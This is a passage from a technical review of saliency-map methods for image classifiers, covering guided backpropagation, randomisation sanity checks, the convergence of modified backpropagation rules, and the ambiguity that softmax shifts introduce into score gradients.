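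To see where this happens, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, using random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference, even though those layers produce the class scores.

Randomising only the first layer of the trained network gave a blurry picture. Randomising a single layer in the middle gave a clean picture with a lot of background, and randomising one near the end of the convolutional part gave a clean picture without background. Earlier layers therefore affect the picture more than later ones.

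Zheng and colleagues found a similar split between layers in a trained VGG-16. Colour disappeared in the lower layers and background in the higher ones, while the object's edges remained. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour. The two outputs looked much alike, except that guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

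The theory does not fully explain why trained networks give the same picture for every class. Nie and colleagues showed that the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly identical histograms. They inferred that the backward pictures from any two units in this layer are almost the same, so any positive mixture of them would look almost the same too. This does not follow, because a histogram shows only how many weights have each value, not which inputs they belong to. For example, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but opposite effects. The experiments with partly random networks are better evidence that the choice of class hardly matters.

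A network can also lose detail without training. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variation in a convolutional layer's input a simple decoder could rebuild from its output. In VGG-16, the share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. When they gave individual layers random weights, the share averaged only about 3 percentage points higher. The layers' design causes most of this loss, so the amount of missing detail is a poor measure of what a network has learned, and it is more informative to look at which details are missing.

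### Do the maps contain any class information?

To measure class sensitivity, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen class scores on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

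This supports the claim that the two modified methods are insensitive to class, but it doesn't show that saliency maps explain classes well. A random network has learned nothing about cats or dogs, yet its saliency maps differ greatly between classes because the noise in them differs. A map has to change with the class to explain a choice between classes, but that change alone is not enough.

The result also seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even the plain gradient's picture hardly depends on the chosen unit. The conflict may come from how the two groups compared pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared them by eye and saw the same bright region over the object. A pixel-by-pixel distance also includes differences in the fine grain within that region, and two noisy maps can share the region yet differ at almost every pixel.

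Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial example, an image with a tiny alteration that makes a network misclassify it. Their altered panda looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same, as expected if these methods redraw the input. Nie and colleagues published only this one example. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, report that all the existing methods they tried gave visually identical maps for original and altered images.

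Gu and Tresp also dispute that guided backpropagation contains no class information. They used photographs containing objects of several classes and computed a map for each class present. The maps for two classes highlighted almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80%. Software normally rescales each map before displaying it, which hides this difference.

A difference in average value is weak evidence, because it is compatible with image recovery. In Nie and colleagues' formula, the class can change the strength of the whole picture, and a dimmer copy of a photograph doesn't show which parts support which class. Gu and Tresp's second step is more convincing. They rescaled the two maps to the same total in each colour channel and subtracted one from the other, which would leave nothing if the maps differed only in strength. For a photograph of a sheepdog,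 the remainder marked the dog's head. They then altered the pixels that each method marked as relevant to an adversarial misclassification. Altering the pixels marked by the subtracted maps restored more of the network's accuracy than altering those marked by other methods. Some class information therefore survives in a trained network, but the usual display obscures it.

### What a sharp picture can prove

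Networks with random weights can produce sharp guided backpropagation pictures, so a sharp picture is no evidence that a network has learned anything. The theorem does not show that pictures from trained networks are unrelated to what those networks compute, although Nie and colleagues come close to saying so. Training determines which parts of the image disappear, though those parts may matter little for any class.

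Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with the results of an occlusion test on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.254 for Grad-CAM. Both correlations are low, but guided backpropagation maps have some relation to the network's score. A map that kept the main object and removed the background would have such a relation even if it were the same for every class.

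The theorem also suggests another explanation for some apparently favourable results. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers guided backpropagation pictures from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16, the more accurate network, as more reliable by an average of 1.00. Grün and colleagues had also found sharper pictures in more accurate networks. But AlexNet's first filters are 11 by 11 pixels, while VGG-16's are 3 by 3, and small filters make image recovery easier. VGG-16 might therefore have produced better pictures even before training. Neither comparison included untrained versions of the networks to rule this out.

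### A different objection from the linear one

All three methods return the weights when applied to a linear model, so they give the same result on the linear examples of Kindermans and colleagues. In a deep network with random weights, guided backpropagation still gives a picture of the cat. If it displayed the weights, the picture should be random. Nie and colleagues therefore needed a model with rectifiers to explain why one method produces a photograph and another produces noise. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports results for guided backpropagation that agree with this analysis, and traces the failures of several other methods to a different cause.

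Kindermans and colleagues showed that the direction of a single filter is a poor estimate of the signal. Nie and colleagues showed that when many such filters fire together, their errors can cancel and leave the whole input, including the parts the classifier should ignore. In the two-input example with an input of (2.5, 2), guided backpropagation through the trained linear unit gives the filter, (1, −1). Through a wide layer of random rectifier units, it would give a multiple of the input. Neither result points in the direction of the signal, which is (0.5, 0).

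## 2018 to 2025: randomisation tests and the dispute over them

Nie and colleagues ran guided backpropagation on networks with random weights to explain why its pictures are sharp. Adebayo and colleagues made random weights the basis of a test for any explanation method. If the map a method produces stays the same when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, the map can't show what the network learned. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a map has changed and about what a failed test proves.

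### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights from the top down, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and adding the next layer down at each step until no learned weights remained. After each step they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In another version, they randomised each layer on its own and left the others as they were.

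In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since these labels have nothing to do with the images, the network has to memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives this network the same map as one trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how images relate to their labels.

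Adebayo and colleagues applied the weight test to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They used both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared maps in several ways:

- Rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. They computed it both with the signs of the values and without them.
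- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- The HOG correlation compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

As a check, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and all the measures came out close to zero.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Clear change | Clear change |
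| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Map breaks into separate regions |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline remains, signs become unrelated | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit remains highlighted |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the input gradient and Grad-CAM pass their randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with random ones.

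The 2018 result for guided backpropagation was partly a mistake. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own version, randomising those layers changed the maps, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that early layers affect the picture most. Randomising the last layer still left the maps the same. The evidence therefore supports the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers, but not that it ignores all the weights.

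### What the edge detector adds

An edge detector uses no network, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods whose maps most resembled an edge detector's output were also the least sensitive to randomisation. They erased everything except the edges from a photograph and computed the maps again. The guided backpropagation maps looked much the same as those for the full photograph. This shows that edges are enough to produce such a map. It does not show that the method is merely an edge detector, because in a trained network it also removes some of the background.

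### Absolute values and black pixels

An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that networks with random weights and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that for one of the methods, integrated gradients, the similarity came from how the maps were compared.

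Integrated gradients averages the input gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image. It then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images there. A pixel that is black in both images therefore gets zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so the maps from any two networks have the same value at most pixels, and the rank correlation between the maps is high whatever the networks' weights.

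The earlier comparison also ignored signs. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have opposite signs at every pixel, but they are identical without their signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They got almost the same value, 0.424, by multiplying the images by random numbers, because a bright pixel tends to get a large value whatever it is multiplied by.

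The October 2018 paper addressed these objections and reported correlations with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the test had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The practical problem remained, because people look at pictures, many of which leave out the signs.

### Why later layers cease to matter

Adebayo and colleagues reported failures for guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues found that many other modified backpropagation methods fail too, and gave a mathematical reason. It is clearest for a version of relevance propagation called the z⁺-rule, which passes down only positive contributions:

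R_i = Σ_j [(x_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (x_k w_kj)⁺] R_j

Here (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the other symbols mean the same as in the basic rule. For a given image, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix (2, 1; 1, 2), where the semicolon separates the rows. Each column is the map produced by starting at one of the upper units. The cosine of the angle between the columns is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

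| Number of layers | Map from the first unit | Map from the second unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each layer triples what the two starting points have in common, the direction (1, 1), but doesn't change the size of their difference, (1, −1), so the relative difference shrinks to a third at every layer. The z⁺-rule would also divide the entries by 3 to keep the total relevance constant, which doesn't affect the cosines.

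A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one. Its product with any vector lies along that direction, and only the length or sign of the result can change. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of layers grows, provided the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The proof works because a sum of positive multiples of several vectors always lies between those vectors. Each further layer narrows the range of possible directions.

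Once the range is narrow enough, the upper layers can change only the map's brightness or sign. The network computes its class scores in the top layer, so the map no longer shows why one class scored highest.

Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the columns of (1, −1; 1, 1) are perpendicular and stay so however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself.

### Measuring the convergence

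Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes in practice. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two lists of random numbers, ran the method's backward pass from each, and computed the cosine between the results at every lower layer, a measure they called cosine similarity convergence. A value near 1 means the starting point hardly affects the result. They used 200 images and five random lists per image, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs.

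The cosine reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified method, including the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition. Relevance propagation also converged with its most common settings. For the z⁺-rule, the median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Relevance propagation converged less in VGG-16 with a very strong weighting of negative contributions, but its maps were then noisier.

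Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, without altering the network. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This is more direct evidence than the weight test because it shows that the converging methods fail to distinguish classes in a normal trained network.

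The theorem doesn't cover all the failures. Guided backpropagation drops negative values during the backward pass, so it isn't a simple product of matrices, and Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' explanation instead. PatternAttribution multiplies patterns by weights, which can give negative entries, so Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge.

They found a likely reason in the formula for a pattern, which multiplies a filter by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating this multiplication would turn almost any filter towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, and a single multiplication moves it part of the way. The patterns within a layer therefore tend to resemble one another. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but randomising VGG-16's last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of PatternAttribution's map, as would happen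 with a nearly rank-one product. This part of the analysis used only one set of patterns.

Sixt and colleagues note that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, which is supposed to find the direction of the signal. But the signals for "cat" and "dog" should differ, and a backward pass that returns the same direction for both can't show the difference.

### Why DeepLIFT passed

DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, was the only modified method that passed. It explains how the output for an image differs from the output for a reference image, such as a blurred copy. DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but each can affect the other, since a negative weight turns negative relevance into positive relevance.

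Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between the two totals from DeepLIFT. The altered version converged like the other methods. The basic rule of relevance propagation, like the original DeepLIFT, didn't converge, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method in networks where it equals gradient times input.

Others had already tried to make the converging methods more sensitive to class. One approach uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the converging rule only in the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, the maps from this approach changed, but mostly in the brightness of some regions, while the details stayed the same.

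They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard test photographs usually contain only one kind of object. A map of such a photograph only had to mark the main object, which also helps explain why PatternAttribution did reasonably well when Schulz and colleagues removed parts of images.

### When the right map shouldn't change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the weight randomisation test depends on the task. An MNIST image contains a digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a network with random weights also responds only to the digit's pixels, so the two maps may be similar and both be correct.

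They expressed this as a problem of confounding, since the task influences both the trained network and the images used to test it. Their solution is to compare the maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t Pr(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)]

S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, M_t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues used only ordinary classification tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew which parts of the image a trained network would have to use.

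In the first experiment, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For a complete digit, the guided backpropagation map differed clearly from the random network's map. In the second experiment, some images contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. On the same images, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

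The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. After training, a ResNet-18 was right about 77% of the time. In the published example, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the specially trained network, but its maps covered both photographs for a random network and for one without the special training.

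These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network learns. But they compare networks trained for different purposes, so the early filters may differ as well as the upper layers. They don't show that the method produces different images for different class scores of the same network, and Sixt and colleagues found almost no difference between such images. A network that isn't trained to recognise baboons can learn filters that discard them, and guided backpropagation will then leave the baboon out whichever score it starts from.

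Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the weight test may be too weak to be useful, because on their tasks the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass.

### Noise and large activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation change little when a network's upper layers are randomised, which counts against them. Yet they did much better than the gradient when Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three modern networks, blurred the 30 regions of each image that a method ranked highest, and measured the fall in the network's output. Most of the team had worked on relevance propagation and had an interest in defending it, but their argument doesn't depend on that method.

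One criticism of the randomisation tests is that they favour noisy maps, because they give a good score when the similarity between maps is low. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers for every map would therefore get an almost perfect score. Rank correlation has the same problem. Input gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

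Binder and colleagues' second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave out the grass both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Networks such as ResNet also have connections that let signals bypass layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

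Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the next layer gives all of them random weights. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's is at least as large is no more than

1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

If the second group has ten times as many units, the limit rises to about 0.10. Regions with large activations will therefore usually dominate in both the trained and the randomised network.

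Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Their argument is convincing, especially as an objection to treating the gradient's low similarity as a sign of quality, but it is weaker as a defence of the methods that fail. Noise in the gradient can't explain why guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for different classes. The preserved activations explain why two maps would highlight some of the same regions, but not why they would be almost indistinguishable.

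Their blurring test also has limits. They acknowledge that blurred patches make the image unlike a normal photograph. A map that marks the main object for every class can still score well on the test.

### How researchers use the test now

The test remains popular, but researchers interpret it more cautiously. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes. The first averages over many samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second measures how much more complex a map becomes after randomisation, instead of comparing maps with one another. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

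*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It finds the gradient and Grad-CAM among the most sensitive methods but adds that sensitivity doesn't make them faithful. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test as one of several diagnostics. With the last three layers of VGG-16 randomised, the maps from a new variant of relevance propagation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

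The choice of measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in explanation maps of a network for medical images. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests almost no change, but the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Maps without negative values can easily have high cosines. In the two-unit example, (5, 4) and (4, 5) have a cosine of 0.976 even though they rank the units in opposite orders. Sixt and colleagues' cosines therefore also call for caution, though many were much closer to 1, and their comparison of classes used a different measure.

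### Maps as information instead of scores

Zheng and colleagues accept that randomising the upper layers changes the maps little, but argue that critics have misunderstood what the maps show. In their view, modified backpropagation shows the information from the input that the network used in its decision, rather than scoring each pixel's importance. This revives the deconvnet's original aim of showing the signal that set off a response.

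Their theory covers guided backpropagation, the z⁺-rule, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, a method that keeps only the largest contributions at each rectifier. They show that all four follow what they call a negative filtering rule. Such a rule removes some terms from the ordinary gradient calculation so that the result has a larger inner product with the activations of the layer below. The inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

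The network from the comparison of the three rectifier rules shows the effect. For the input (2, 1), its gradient was (1, −1) and its guided backpropagation map was (1, 0).

| Map | Inner product with the input | Cosine with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (1, −1) | 1 | 0.32 |
| Guided backpropagation, (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |

Each active unit adds its activation times its backward value to the inner product. Since the activations are positive, dropping the negative backward values makes the total larger. Zheng and colleagues call the cosine "input alignment" and argue that it explains why the maps look like the photograph.

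But a larger inner product doesn't guarantee a larger cosine. For example, suppose the image is (1, 1) and two active units have weights (3, 0) and (2, −1) and backward values of 1 and −1. The gradient is (3, 0) − (2, −1) = (1, 1), which equals the image. Guided backpropagation drops the negative backward value and gives (3, 0), so the inner product rises from 2 to 3 while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. The rule alone therefore doesn't ensure that a map will resemble its input.

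Two theorems fill part of this gap. The first extends Nie and colleagues' image-recovery theorem to every negative filtering rule and to any random weights that favour no direction. The second concerns deeper networks. If a layer's filters are equal in length and at right angles to one another, backward values proportional to the layer's activations produce a map at least as close to the input as independent random values do. Alignment in an upper layer therefore helps alignment in the layer below.

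Experiments on VGG-16 are consistent with this account. The cosine similarity between the map and the input rose as Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient's rule with a modified one in more layers. It was much higher with random weights than with trained ones. Trained filters are further from being at right angles to each other and vary more in length, so they meet the theorem's conditions less well.

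### Tests against the earlier theories

Zheng and colleagues also present three experiments as evidence that their theory predicts more than the others. In the first, random weights that favoured no direction worked about as well as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 gave poorer alignment and distorted colours. This supports the wider theorem but doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who proved what happens with normally distributed weights and did not claim that other weights must do worse.

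In the second experiment, Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' claim that upper layers don't matter. However, setting most weights to zero can easily create columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes both cases. The experiment does show that the maps can respond to drastic changes in the upper layers.

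In their third experiment, Zheng and colleagues addressed Binder and colleagues' argument about large activations. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive ones. The two maps differed in the lower layers but not in the higher layers. They conclude that large activations do not explain why the maps stay stable.

The same result is a problem for their own interpretation. Very small activations usually contribute little to a decision, so if they produce the same picture as the largest ones, the picture can't be specific to the information that determined the decision.

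### Feeding the map back into the network

The most direct test of the new interpretation uses the map as an input. Zheng and colleagues rescaled guided backpropagation maps to the range of normal images and gave them to the network, a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs with an accuracy of 92.47%. They then compared how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the decision for the photograph, c, and for the map, c*:

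S = 1 − Σ|c* − c| / Σ|c|

If the contributions are (3, 1) for the photograph and (2, 1.5) for the map, the score is 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625. A score of 1 means nothing changed.

The scores fell into two groups, above and below zero, and the network made fewer mistakes on photographs in the higher group. The maps therefore contain some information about how the network handles an image. The score was also more closely related to accuracy than a similar measure that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels.

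Zheng and colleagues also tested networks with backdoors, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger. The maps highlighted the triggers of four kinds of backdoor, but were enough to reproduce most of the network's response for only two. One of the other two distorts the whole image instead of adding a distinct mark. They conclude that some features affect a decision only in combination with their surroundings.

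These results show that the maps often contain enough information for the network to reach a similar decision, but not that they contain only the information it used, because a method that returned the photograph unchanged would always score 1. Zheng and colleagues did not report scores for an edge detector or for maps from a network with random weights, either of which could have shown how much of the result comes from copying the image. The low-scoring group is also hard to interpret, because the map may be missing something important or may look too unlike a photograph.

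A backward pass can also start from a layer's activations, to follow how information changes on its way through the network. In one example, the network classified a magnifying loupe as a bathtub. In maps from successively higher layers, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. The maps plausibly show which details survived, but this kind of backward pass doesn't use any class score, so it can't show why "bathtub" scored above "loupe".

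The evidence supports the more modest claim that modified backpropagation shows some of the input information that survives the network's layers. With Yona and Greenfeld's pair of photographs, for example, the irrelevant baboon disappeared from the map after training. But the class score does not necessarily use the information that survives, and Sixt and colleagues' comparison of classes suggests that the maps rarely separate what it uses from what it doesn't.

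The theory doesn't help to identify the signal in Kindermans and colleagues' sense either, because a map perfectly aligned with the input would include the distractor. A map that excludes the distractor has to differ from the input in the right places, and the theory doesn't predict where a trained network's map will differ.

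## 2017 to 2023: what the plain gradient reveals about a trained network

The input gradient passes the randomisation tests that guided backpropagation fails, and because it is a true derivative, it correctly measures how the class score responds to tiny changes in the input. But it may still reveal little about how a network tells one class from another, or which part of a photograph led to its answer. Several research groups examined both problems between 2017 and 2023.

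### Shifting every image by a constant

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) looked for a change to the inputs that should leave any explanation unchanged. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b, which changes by w·m when m is added to every image, so they replaced b with b − w·m. The new network had the same weights, gradients and predictions as the old one, and the same accuracy of 98.3%.

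For example, a unit with weights (2, 1) and no bias outputs 2 for a white pixel next to a black one, (1, 0). In the new coding, the same image is (0, −1) and the bias is 3, so the output is still 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), which moves the credit from the white pixel to the black one.

| Aim of the method | Same map after the shift | Different map after the shift |
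|---|---|---|
| Function | Input gradient | |
| Signal | Guided backpropagation, PatternNet | |
| Attribution | PatternAttribution, integrated gradients with a black baseline | Gradient times input, basic relevance propagation, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros |

The attributions that changed all measure contributions from zero, which means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Either comparison may be reasonable, provided the reader knows which one it is. Attributions measured from a black baseline stay the same because the baseline shifts with the images. PatternAttribution also stays the same because it relies on covariances, which don't change when every image shifts by the same amount.

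The shift can also be a picture. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered box to every image and compensated as before, integrated gradients failed even with the black baseline. They then computed the shift that would make gradient times input equal to a hand-drawn cat for one particular digit, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic relevance propagation all showed a cat as the explanation for the digit, but PatternAttribution did not. Normalising the data to undo the shift would prevent this, but other transformations could cause similar problems.

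The gradient passes this test by construction, because the two networks have identical weights. It fails a similar test in which the software divides each pixel by its standard deviation and the first-layer weights are rescaled to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but each entry of the gradient is multiplied by that pixel's standard deviation, so pixels that vary a lot look brighter. A gradient therefore describes the function only in the units of the network's inputs.

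### Adding the same term to every class score

A more serious ambiguity lies at the other end of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a softmax responds only to differences between class scores. If g(x) is any function of the image, adding it to every score changes no probability:

exp(S_i + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

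The factor exp(g) cancels. The gradient of each score, though, becomes ∇S_i + ∇g, and g can be anything.

Take a classifier with two inputs whose class scores are x₁ and −x₁, and add 10x₂ to both.

| | Original | After adding 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | x₁ and −x₁ | x₁ + 10x₂ and −x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Gradient of the first score | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the difference between the scores | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
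| Gradient of the first probability, where x₁ = 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

A saliency map of the altered classifier would show the second input ten times as bright as the first, although changing the second input cannot affect any probability.

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps from class scores, so the maps are subject to this problem. The explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues are not, because they are gradients of probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided probabilities for their class images because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. That dependence is an advantage when explaining a decision, since the decision depends on how the scores compare. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) had already noted in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that the differences between scores carry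 information about the decision, while a single score need not carry any.

Others have since demonstrated the effect on image classifiers. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same term, which depends strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, to every class score. The Grad-CAM map then failed to locate a football correctly, while the map computed from probabilities stayed the same. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that a similar shift can brighten or dim a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM, without changing any probability. According to *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), this freedom to shift the scores also makes it harder to train networks not to rely on the background, because a network can satisfy a penalty on its map without changing its predictions.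 The paper instead uses maps that contrast the classes.

These demonstrations prove that a misleading common term is possible, but not that ordinary networks contain a large one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two training runs could produce models with equal probabilities and very different score gradients. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does nothing to prevent this apart from any penalty on large weights.

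Probabilities have a drawback of their own, because their gradients shrink when a network is confident. The gradient of the loss shrinks too, which is why *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data from several kinds of source, uses scores. With two classes, every pixel's value shrinks by the same factor, so a map rescaled for display looks the same, but maps of different images are no longer comparable. The gradient of the difference between two scores avoids both problems, provided that someone chooses the rival class. With many classes, the log probability weights the rivals automatically:

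∇ log P_i = ∇S_i − Σ_j P_j ∇S_j

The second term is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the value of the work it reviews as showing that starting from the softmax output gives this kind of weighted contrast. Usage has been slow to change, and the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still defines the output to be explained as the class score.

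So a score gradient does describe a function, but training constrains that function only relative to the other scores. Gradients of probabilities can also mislead, because a gradient describes a function only in an extremely small neighbourhood of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a fine ripple to the loss. For a single input x, a ripple of 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 10. The new gradient is correct, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of a visible change to the image.

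### The implicit model of the data

If the common term can be anything, it is puzzling that the score gradients of trained networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that the structure comes from a model of the data hidden inside the classifier. One can read the exponential of a class score as the probability density of finding that image together with that class:

p(x, i) = exp(S_i(x)) / Z

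Here Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Computing the probability of class i for a given image by Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax, so this reading is consistent with what the classifier does. Since Z doesn't depend on the image, it also follows that

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇S_i(x)

On this interpretation, the score gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class, possibly in ways that all the classes share.

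The two-input classifier can illustrate the difference. Suppose the members of the two classes are normally distributed with a variance of 1 around (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Leaving out constants, their log densities are x₁ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) and −x₁ − ½(x₁² + x₂²), which are the original scores, x₁ and −x₁, plus a common term. At the point (0.5, 2), this term changes the gradient of the first score from (1, 0) to (0.5, −2). The second entry is large because 2 is an unusual value for the second input in both classes, not because that input helps to tell them apart.

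To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first used standard training. The second added a score-matching penalty, which pulls the gradient of the network's implicit log density towards that of the real data. (Statisticians call that gradient a "score", which is unrelated to the class score.) The third added a penalty with the opposite effect, and the fourth penalised large gradients. They then generated images by following the gradients of each network's class scores from random starting points, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

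| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients of the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty also looked much more like the objects in the photographs, while the opposite penalty produced the noisiest gradients.

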